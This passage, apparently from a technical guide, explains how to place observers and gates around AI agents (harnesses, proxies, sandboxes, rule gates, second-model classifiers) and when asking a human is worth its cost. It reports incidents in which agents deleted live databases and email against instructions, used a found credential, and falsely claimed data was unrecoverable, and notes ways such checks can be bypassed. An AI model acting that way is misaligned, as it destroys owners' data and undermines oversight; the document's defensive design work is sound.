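| Harness | The tool, its arguments, the conversation and the trigger | What a script does once it is running, and programs outside the harness |
| Proxy in front of the tools | Every call to the services behind it, from any agent | Usually the reason for the call, and any route that avoids the proxy |
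| Sandbox | File and network access by all the code inside | Whether a permitted action is the right one |
| Receiving service | Every request, and the current state of its own records | The conversation, and effects on other services |

An instruction in the prompt isn't a gate. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that prompts can request behavior but can't guarantee it. Instructions are still worth writing, since Qu and colleagues' paired test found that agents overstepped far less when the prompt stated the scope. But a stated scope can't block an action the agent attempts anyway.

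The harness has the best information for judging an action because it can compare, say, a proposed refund with the customer's message and the owner's standing grant. But it can't judge a script's actions this way once the script is running. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls, and the second model reviews the program once before it runs, not each call inside it. The owner's "deny" rules still apply to those calls, but a rule that matches the wording of a command can miss the same command written another way.

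A proxy is a separate program that receives an agent's calls before they reach the tools. Yan (2026) built one for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* When the proxy discovers a tool, a model reads the tool's name, description and input format and labels its likely consequences, such as spending or deleting. The proxy stores the labels and applies the user's rules to each later call. On 100 tools that the model had not seen before, many of them ambiguous by design, the model named the main action correctly for 90.0% and matched the full set of human labels for 69.0%.

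Yan's proxy doesn't base its labels on the arguments of a call, so it gives a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment the same label. A different proxy could check the arguments, since the whole call passes through it. Tool descriptions are a harder problem because the tool's maker writes them and may be careless or dishonest.

The sandbox is the only one of these positions that confines a script while it runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on all the code inside. But it cannot detect a mistaken refund or, in UT Austin's example, a wrong grade. Anthropic also warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the folder the agent is working in. By default, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox, sometimes without a prompt, and the owner must turn on a strict setting to prevent this.

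A gate at the payment service covers every refund request, whether it comes from the agent, a script or a thief with a stolen token. The service can also check facts that the agent may have wrong, such as whether the order exists and whether somebody has already refunded it. But it doesn't have access to the agent's reason for requesting the refund. A small firm also can't add its own code to the systems of a bank or an email provider, so it has to rely on the limits they offer.

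The positions work best together. The firm could have the sandbox block every network connection except the one to the gate, keep the payment token out of the sandbox, and set a cap at the payment service. A script the assistant wrote would then have no route to the payment service and no credential to use there. The sandbox would ensure that each refund reaches an observer who judges it.

### The Replit database

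An agent can break a rule that exists only in its prompt, as Replit's agent did in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with the agent and had declared a freeze on changes. By SaaStr's count, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it ran a command that pushed structural changes straight to the live database and wiped out the app's records of executives and companies.

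When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked and violated an instruction to wait for human approval, according to Fortune (2025). An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause, but the technical conditions are clearer. Lemkin hadn't realized that the preview and the live app shared a single database, and according to SaaStr, Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. No person saw the exact change before it ran. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

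Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced separate databases for development and live use, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix. Replit's current documentation states that the agent can't modify the live database and instead uses a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version only when the owner publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval before applying them.

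The check has moved from the prompt to the database and the publishing step, where it applies whether or not the agent follows its instructions. An owner can still lose data by approving a flagged change without reading it.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages without asking.

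Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Dataconomy attributes the compaction to the volume of mail in the real inbox. Yue ordered the agent to stop, but the deletions continued. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of those messages. According to her post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, she couldn't stop the agent remotely and had to rush to the computer that hosted it. TechBriefly and Dataconomy report that more than 200 emails were lost, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

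If Yue's explanation is right, the weeks of good behavior showed only how the agent acted while the instruction was in its context, and the larger inbox triggered the compaction that removed it. A rule in the harness that held every deletion for approval would have survived compaction because it would have been outside the conversation. A stop order in a chat is also just text to the model unless the harness intercepts it.

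Claude Code's auto mode partly solves this problem. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the reviewing model blocks matching actions. But it finds the boundary by rereading the conversation at each check, so compaction can remove this protection too. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

### Later incidents

Similar reports have continued, though most rest on the affected person's account. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent in the tool Cursor deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent used a credential it had found in the company's code, and that the backups were lost too. A list of approved tools does not cover routes like this one, where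 the agent can read a credential from a file.

Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's next season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

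AI systems can act so fast that it is hard to rely on a person to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code of about 466 files per second. A person who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files, so the check has to come before the first deletion.

### Actions that skip the observer

Reviewing every action takes time and money, so designers exempt some. Claude Code's auto mode first applies the owner's rules, which can settle an action immediately. It then lets through most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the second model.

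The argument for exempting project edits is that a developer can usually inspect and reverse them later, but an edited file can do harm when somebody runs it. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by having the second model check changes before the agent saves them to the shared code history, to see whether they would send out secrets when run. Exempt reads raise a similar problem. If the agent reads a sensitive file without review, the gate has to block any later action that would send the information out.

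Owners create exemptions as well, often larger ones than they intend. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any rule that allows every command of a general programming language, since such a rule would exempt any program the agent wrote from the gate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had set up such a rule for Python.

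OpenAI's Codex draws the line at the sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, all without network access. It has to ask before doing anything beyond that, and in the Auto-review mode a second model answers. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
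| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewed and refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Trębacz and colleagues label the snapshot illustrative and say that the ratios vary with the task and the sandbox settings. In the snapshot, the reviewer saw 7.2% of the actions. That may be enough if the sandbox made the other 92.8% harmless, but the snapshot doesn't show whether it did. They also warn that a model could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees.

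Exemptions also change what an observer's miss rate means. Let $u$ be the share of unacceptable actions that skip the observer, and $m$ the observer's miss rate on those it sees. The miss rate of the whole arrangement is

$$u + (1-u)\,m.$$

The firm's observer missed 20% of the bad actions that reached it. If 10% of all bad actions never reach it, the overall miss rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2$, or 28%. OpenAI's 92.8% is a share of all actions, not just the bad ones, so it can't be used as $u$. Estimating $u$ requires sampling the exempt actions and checking them for harm. The firm should do this for its assistant's workspace, which is safe to exempt only as long as nothing runs or sends the files stored there.

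### What a gate can enforce

Even a gate that sees everything can't enforce every rule. Ramnauth and colleagues describe its effect mathematically in their Grounded Observer, a framework that adapts safety methods from robotics. Let $s$ be the current state, including the conversation so far, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the model proposes action $a$. The observer determines a set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ of admissible actions. The combined system then acts according to

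$$\pi^{O}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\},$$

where the last factor is 1 for an admissible action and 0 for any other. The symbol $\propto$ means that the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they add to 1. Suppose the assistant would save a draft with probability 0.5, move an appointment with 0.3 and delete a file with 0.2. If deletion is inadmissible, the other two probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375.

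The gate prevents a deletion by multiplying its probability by zero, whereas a classifier that only raises an alarm can detect the deletion but leaves its probability at 0.2. A harness can produce the filtered probabilities by discarding a refused proposal and asking the model again. In practice, the harness usually tells the model about the refusal, which changes $s$ and may change what the model proposes next.

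If no proposal is admissible, the framework tries again a limited number of times or takes a safe default action. Ramnauth and colleagues don't offer an absolute guarantee, because their observer has to estimate which actions are admissible. They used the framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, so there is little direct evidence that it works for office tools.

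Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) asks which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only halt it. The answer is that they must be safety properties, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. If $P$ is the set of runs that obey the rule, and a run $\sigma$ breaks it, then some opening part of the run, $\sigma[..i]$, already rules out every good continuation $\tau$:

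$$\sigma \notin P \implies \exists i\; \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P.$$

A monitor that can only halt an AI assistant can enforce the rule "After reading the personnel file, send nothing outside the office". It only needs to record whether the assistant has read the file, and halt the run if the assistant then tries to send something outside. It can't enforce "every complaint eventually gets a reply". An unanswered complaint might still get a reply later, so the rule is never definitely broken, and halting the assistant would only prevent the reply. With a deadline, the rule is broken once the deadline passes without a reply, but halting the assistant doesn't prevent that.

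Some rules about secrecy also fall outside Schneider's class. A reply reveals something about other customers if changing their data would have changed the reply. A monitor that watches a single run can't make that comparison. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as one that forbids the AI system from opening other customers' records during that run.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a monitor, called an edit automaton, that can also suppress one action and let the run continue, or insert an action that the program didn't propose. Its output must always obey the rule, and a run that already obeys the rule must keep its meaning. Suppose the firm requires an accounting entry for every refund. A monitor that can only halt must either allow the refund or halt the run when the assistant proposes the refund, before it is clear whether the entry will follow. An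 edit automaton can withhold the refund until the assistant proposes the entry, and then release both.

An agent's model normally waits for the result of one call before choosing the next, so the harness has to report that the refund is pending. By inserting actions, the harness can also enforce a weak form of the complaint rule. It can send a standard acknowledgment to any customer the assistant has left unanswered, though it can't make the assistant write a useful reply.

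## Writing the rules that sort actions

A gate that no action can bypass still needs rules for which actions to allow, log, hold or block. Most designs sort actions by their consequences and set a default outcome for each group. Holding every action for a person's approval would defeat the purpose of an assistant that also works at night.

### Tiers of consequence

The most common criterion is whether anyone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes: actions that have no effect, actions the agent can reverse exactly, actions it can make up for at a known cost, actions it can repair only with outside help, and irreversible actions. An action counts as exactly reversible only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An email that a customer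 has read fails the last condition, even if the agent deletes it from the sent folder.

Reversibility alone is a poor guide, and Waghmare and Sufi don't offer it as a substitute for severity. An appointment confirmation is irreversible, but if it is mistaken, the firm only has to apologize. Making the shared drive public takes one click to reverse, but strangers may have copied everything by then. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) therefore also grades actions by whether the effect reaches anyone besides the user and whether it gives somebody lasting access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes and puts creating sub-agents and granting them credentials in the last one, because such actions amplify what agents can do.

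The UT Austin lecture combines consequence and reversibility in five tiers. Adapted to the firm, they look like this:

| Tier | Examples at the firm | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read new mail, look up the sender's orders | Allow |
| Private and reversible | Save a draft in the assistant's workspace | Allow |
| Shared and reversible | Move an appointment, with the old time on record | Allow and log, and notify an employee |
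| External and consequential | Email a customer, issue a refund | Hold for a person, unless a narrower rule allows it |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete the only copy of a file, change who has access | Block, and leave it to the owner |

In the lecture's version, two people together or an emergency procedure can release an action in the last tier. A firm with a few employees and an agent that works at night is better off blocking those actions outright.

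Some actions fit more than one tier. For example, moving an appointment may send the customer an automatic notice, which the firm cannot take back. Waghmare and Sufi would classify the move by whether the firm can restore the old time, but they concede that clearer guidance is needed on how to distinguish a deliberate message from an incidental notice.

A tool's name isn't enough to set its tier, since the same file-deletion tool can remove a duplicate or the only copy. Waghmare and Sufi start each tool at the class of its broadest effect and lower it only for narrowly defined calls. They class any call that no rule recognizes as irreversible. They labeled 536 tools this way with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 ratings, only 75 matched the original labels, while 67 rated the tool as harder to undo and 6 as easier. A review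 by one of the two authors can't establish which labels are right, but since most of the mismatches were toward harder to undo, the firm has reason to check any tool it labels reversible in its first draft.

### A gate made of rules

The simplest observer is a deterministic gate, which applies fixed rules, as Progent does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes one that works in three steps.

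1. **Propose.** The model picks an action type from a finite list and fills in its parameters, such as a refund with an order number and an amount.
2. **Decide.** A program with no language model in it evaluates a function $\sigma(\text{action}, \text{parameters}, \text{context})$, whose value is "allow" or "deny". The context includes the agent's identity and the source of the data it is using.
3. **Execute.** If the value is "allow", trusted code turns the proposal into a real call to the payment service. The model never writes that call itself.

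If the program is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action to run. A persuasive email may lead the model to propose a $5,000 refund, but the program will still block it because it exceeds the $50 limit.

Designers disagree about what should happen when the gate breaks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which adds escalation as a third outcome, requires the gate to fail closed, meaning that it refuses the action if the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) lets a call go ahead if the gate's code crashes, so that bugs don't cause new false blocks. The firm would lose less money from a refund delayed a day by a bug than from one that nobody checked.

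In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 such rules for simulated customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The gate lets reads through unchecked. Before a call that changes something can run, the gate compares the call with records the agent has already retrieved. The shop's rules check, for example, that the order belongs to this customer, that a return concerns a delivered order, and that a refund goes to a payment method on record. If a rule needs evidence the agent hasn't retrieved, the gate returns the call with the reason, and the agent can look up the record and try again.

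Kimi K2.5's success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.6% on the shop's tasks but fell from 90.8% to 76.5% on the telecom tasks, where two other models also did worse. The method also adds a running list of retrieved records to the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the gate.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, like the earlier one about the personnel file, depends on what has already happened in a run. Once the agent has read data, the rule holds any call that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could tell which action carried it out. The rule would have held all 29 actions, while a rule that only separated reads from writes would have held 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating web retrieval as a possible way for data to leave. Over 1,209 harmless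 runs, the tested rule raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. The test shows which actions would have waited for a person, who might still have approved them.

A rule of this kind can easily be too strict for an assistant that reads strangers' mail. One of Bhattarai and Vu's sample rules denies access to confidential records right after untrusted input unless a user confirms. Every run of the firm's assistant starts with untrusted input, so the rule would stop each run at the first order lookup. It is more practical to limit each run to the sender's own orders, as the firm's access matrix does.

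Like Progent, any gate of this kind fails to stop harm done through permitted actions. No fixed rule can check whether a complaint is true, whether a reply is insulting, or whether the owner would have wanted to refund this customer. Someone has to judge such cases, and the firm has to decide when that is worth the effort.

### When asking is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is unwanted and $L$ the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead. Let $r$ be the reviewer's catch rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and let $c$ be the cost of asking and waiting. Acting without asking has an expected cost of $pL$. Asking costs $c$, and an unwanted action still gets past the reviewer with probability $1-r$. Asking is therefore cheaper when

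$$c + p(1-r)L < pL, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p\,r\,L > c.$$

Suppose that 1% of actions of some kind are unwanted and that asking costs €2. One reviewer catches 90% of the unwanted actions, and another catches 13.6%, the rate human reviewers achieved in one experiment.

| Loss $L$ | Catch rate $r$ | $prL$ | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
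| €5,000 | 0.9 | €45.00 | €50.00 | €7.00 | Ask |
| €5,000 | 0.136 | €6.80 | €50.00 | €45.20 | Ask |
| €500 | 0.9 | €4.50 | €5.00 | €2.50 | Ask |
| €500 | 0.136 | €0.68 | €5.00 | €6.32 | Act |

When the possible loss is €5,000, asking either reviewer is worthwhile, although the weak one reduces the expected cost by less than €5. At €500, only the good reviewer is worth asking. The threshold is €222 for the good reviewer and €1,471 for the weak one, so between those amounts the right rule depends on who answers.

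*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) splits the cost $c$ into a fee for the answer and the cost of the delay, which is an expected wait of $1/a$ periods at $w$ per period. If an answer takes €0.50 of an employee's time and each hour of delay costs €0.10, $c$ is €2 for a 15-hour overnight wait and €6.50 for a 60-hour weekend wait. The good reviewer saves €4.50 on a €500 loss, so asking about the same action can be worthwhile on a Tuesday night but not on a Friday night.

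The agent's own confidence is an unreliable source for $p$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use the same comparison with a reviewer who is always right, so their agent should ask when its chance of being correct is below $1 - c/L$. They tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. A model trained on this rule chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, but only about 84% of the time without that figure. Estimating $p$ is therefore harder than learning to compare the costs. The firm can estimate $p$ from past actions. In its 100-day review, 50 of 3,000 outward actions were unacceptable, or 1.7%, but separate counts for refunds, emails and deletions would be more useful than this average.

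The catch rate isn't constant either. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. After $\ell$ requests, the catch rate is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle without tiring. With $C = 25$, the catch rate is 90% at the 30th request and 20% from the 65th onward. In Turan's simulation with this capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the gate asked about everything, and 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so only the general point carries over: each question may lower the catch rate on the questions after it, and $c$ should include that.

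The reviewer's false blocks make asking less worthwhile. If the false-block rate is $f$ and each wanted action is worth $B$, then asking is worthwhile only when $prL > c + (1-p)fB$. So it matters what "90% reliable" refers to. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent can hand its whole task to a senior one, which gets a share $q$ of all tasks right. At the junior's last step, handing over is worthwhile only if the junior's chance of being right is below $q - c/L$. A junior that is right 99% of the time should never hand over to a senior with $q = 0.9$, however large the loss. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions and approves all the good ones is far more useful than that senior.

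### Blocking instead of asking

Blocking prevents the loss and takes nobody's time, but the firm gives up the benefit $B$ whenever the action was wanted. The expected cost is $(1-p)B$, so blocking beats asking when

$$(1-p)B < c + p(1-r)L.$$

If an action could lose the firm €5,000 and is worth less than about €7, blocking it costs less than asking the good reviewer. With the weak reviewer, the threshold is about €46. A firm with a weak reviewer therefore has reason to block more of the dangerous actions and to ask less about the minor ones. Deleting an old file from the shared drive saves the firm almost nothing, so blocking the deletion makes sense even if such deletions are rarely mistakes.

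A gate can also preserve part of the benefit of an action it blocks. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) gives each of seven classes of action a safe default to replace a blocked action. For example, the software can record a proposed database change instead of making it, or save a message as a draft for approval instead of sending it. An employee then has less left to do in the morning.

### Horvitz's thresholds

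The choice between acting, asking and doing nothing is older than language models. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability $g$ that the user wanted this help. The expected utility of acting was

$$EU(\text{act}) = g\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-g)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

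with similar formulas for asking and for doing nothing. Each formula gives a straight line when plotted against $g$, and the program should choose whichever option has the highest line. An unwanted question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but a question is also worth less than immediate help when the user does want it. Asking is therefore best in the middle, between two thresholds. Below the lower one LookOut did nothing, and above the upper one it went ahead. Users could set both thresholds themselves.

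The costs used above give similar thresholds for a gate. Asking is best when

$$\frac{c}{rL} < p < \frac{B-c}{B+(1-r)L}.$$

For an action worth €20 with a possible loss of €500 and a €2 cost of asking, the good reviewer is worth asking when $p$ is between 0.4% and 26%. The gate should allow the action below this range and block it above. For the weak reviewer, the range shrinks to between 2.9% and 4.0%, so nearly every rule should be a plain "allow" or "block" with a reviewer like that.

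LookOut didn't need a catch rate, because users were stating their own wishes and its typical mistake was to open an unwanted calendar. But an employee who approves a refund has to judge facts about somebody else's order, and the money may be gone before anyone notices an error.

### The value of deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system has an incentive to let a person make the final decision. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot is designed to maximize the action's value to the human, $U$, but is uncertain what that value is.

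A human who judges correctly allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Without the human, the robot can only act or not act according to its average estimate, which is worth $\max(E[U],0)$. The value of deferring is the difference,

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0) \geq 0.$$

$\Delta$ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose the action brings a benefit $B$ with probability $1-p$ and a loss $L$ with probability $p$, and is worth taking on average. Then $\Delta = pL$. This equals $prL$ from the rule for asking when the reviewer is perfect ($r = 1$) and consulting them has no downside.

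Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In their model, the human allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means worse judgment, so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. That seems too optimistic for an office reviewer, who may approve a disastrous request without reading it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is confident about what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

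Even a perfectly rational reviewer can judge poorly without the right information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on 2.0.

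If the agent always asks without describing the code, the human should approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. If the agent tells the human which type of code it has, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average is 2. An approval request should therefore include whatever the agent knows that the reviewer doesn't.

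The game assumes that the agent shares the human's goals, but an agent influenced by an injected instruction may not. A gate doesn't need that assumption, because the harness holds the action whether or not the agent would choose to wait.

### When people write the rules

Yan tested whether ordinary users can write rules that protect them. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email and travel preparations. The assistant took 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

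Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed 8 actions itself and left 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, for each of 44 people to decide. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

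| Result | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the design with model review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the required actions under every design. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably reduce the total time, and participants felt equally in control under all three designs.

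The rules left most decisions to be made case by case. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 rule-writers faced 245 cases of overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. People were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, so 148 overreach actions went ahead, all but 15 of them with a person's approval at the time.

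Rule-writers approved every kind of overreach more often than the other participants did:

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
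| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this gap may come from selection. A participant who chose "never" for private information didn't get a question about it, so those who did were probably more permissive already. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because across all 245 cases, including the automatic ones, 60% of overreach went ahead under the rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action.

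Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since people using the design with model review got about as many questions and approved fewer actions. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already taken care of safety, or took a question as a sign that the action was within the rules. Yan's data can't confirm either idea. Recruitment also complicates the comparison, because Yan later added participants only to the rule-writing group. The original random sample showed a similar difference of 25.0 points, but it had only 16 rule-writers.

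The experiment may also overstate the harm. Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, and Yan counted an action as overreach if the task hadn't called for it, even if the participant was happy to have it. Most people under every design approved the call to the airport. Even so, when rule-writers were asked about something of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never do, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

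### Rules that settle something

One reason people choose "ask" is that a category is too broad for a single answer. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass, and the "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 required actions. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action in the experiment was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing required. They didn't know in advance which actions would come up, and "ask" let them put off the decision.

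Yan suggests narrower rules, based on the recipient, amount or purpose, and a preview of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to the user. For the firm, rules of this kind might be:

- Allow and log a confirmation to a customer whose appointment is already in the calendar.
- Allow and log a refund of up to $50 to the original card if the records show a late delivery and no earlier refund, at most three times a day.
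- Block every deletion of a file that has no backup.
- Hold every other outward action for an employee.

The refund rule follows from the cost comparison. If asking a reviewer costs $2 and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, asking about a $50 refund is worthwhile only when more than 4.4% of such refunds are unwanted. The daily limit is there because an error in a standing rule could lose $50 many times over before anyone reads the log. The limit keeps that loss to $150 a day.

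Some systems build narrow rules from the answers to earlier questions. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a user can answer a question with "always allow this pattern", and the software then writes a permanent rule for that exact flow of information. Yan similarly proposes that when a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could suggest a rule for the user to confirm. Both methods would reduce the number of questions, but they depend on the quality of the original answers. Yan's rule-writers approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and turning those approvals into rules would have allowed that overreach permanently. The firm's owner would do better to write new rules from the log, with a week's decisions and their results in view, than from a prompt that interrupts other work.

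## Building an observer from a second model

Coding agents used to prompt the user before almost every command, leaving the user to make the judgments that fixed rules can't. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second language model answer most of those prompts.

### Why companies replaced the prompts

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, but they may do so because they want something different, not because they read plans more closely than permission prompts.

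How users avoided the prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI, where frustrated users switch to a mode without a sandbox. A weaker check that stays on can therefore be safer than a strict one that users turn off.

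Sessions that use OpenAI's Auto-review stop to wait for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Trębacz and colleagues also explain why the agent shouldn't review itself. OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which pressures it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

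### Auto mode, step by step

If neither the owner's rules nor the built-in exemptions settle whether an action can run, it goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. As Anthropic described it at launch, the classifier starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and leans toward blocking. If the filter allows the action, the action runs at once. Otherwise, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

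In Anthropic's launch tests, the reasoning stage cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the filter has to be strict, because the reasoning stage receives only the actions that the filter flags. It can't catch a dangerous action that the filter passes, and it sometimes clears one that the filter flagged.

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action would do, not how the command looks. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the program does. It then applies the rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its current configuration guide:

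1. Hard blocks apply whatever the user has requested. The built-in one covers sending sensitive data outside the trusted environment.
2. Soft blocks cover other risky actions, such as destroying files that existed before the session.
3. Exceptions lift soft blocks for routine work, such as installing software that the project already lists as required.
4. An explicit request from the user lifts any remaining soft block, but only if it describes the exact action.

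The last step checks user intent. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who approves an action in conversation must also name whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

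In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the user had requested. A rule that only checked whether the user had asked for an access change would have allowed it.

Owners can add rules and name trusted systems in ordinary prose. If an owner writes a new list without the marker that keeps the defaults, they discard every built-in rule in that list, which could include the hard block on sending data out. In a company, a developer's exception can override one of the company's soft blocks. Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored in the project folder, because anyone who can change the project could otherwise add exceptions.

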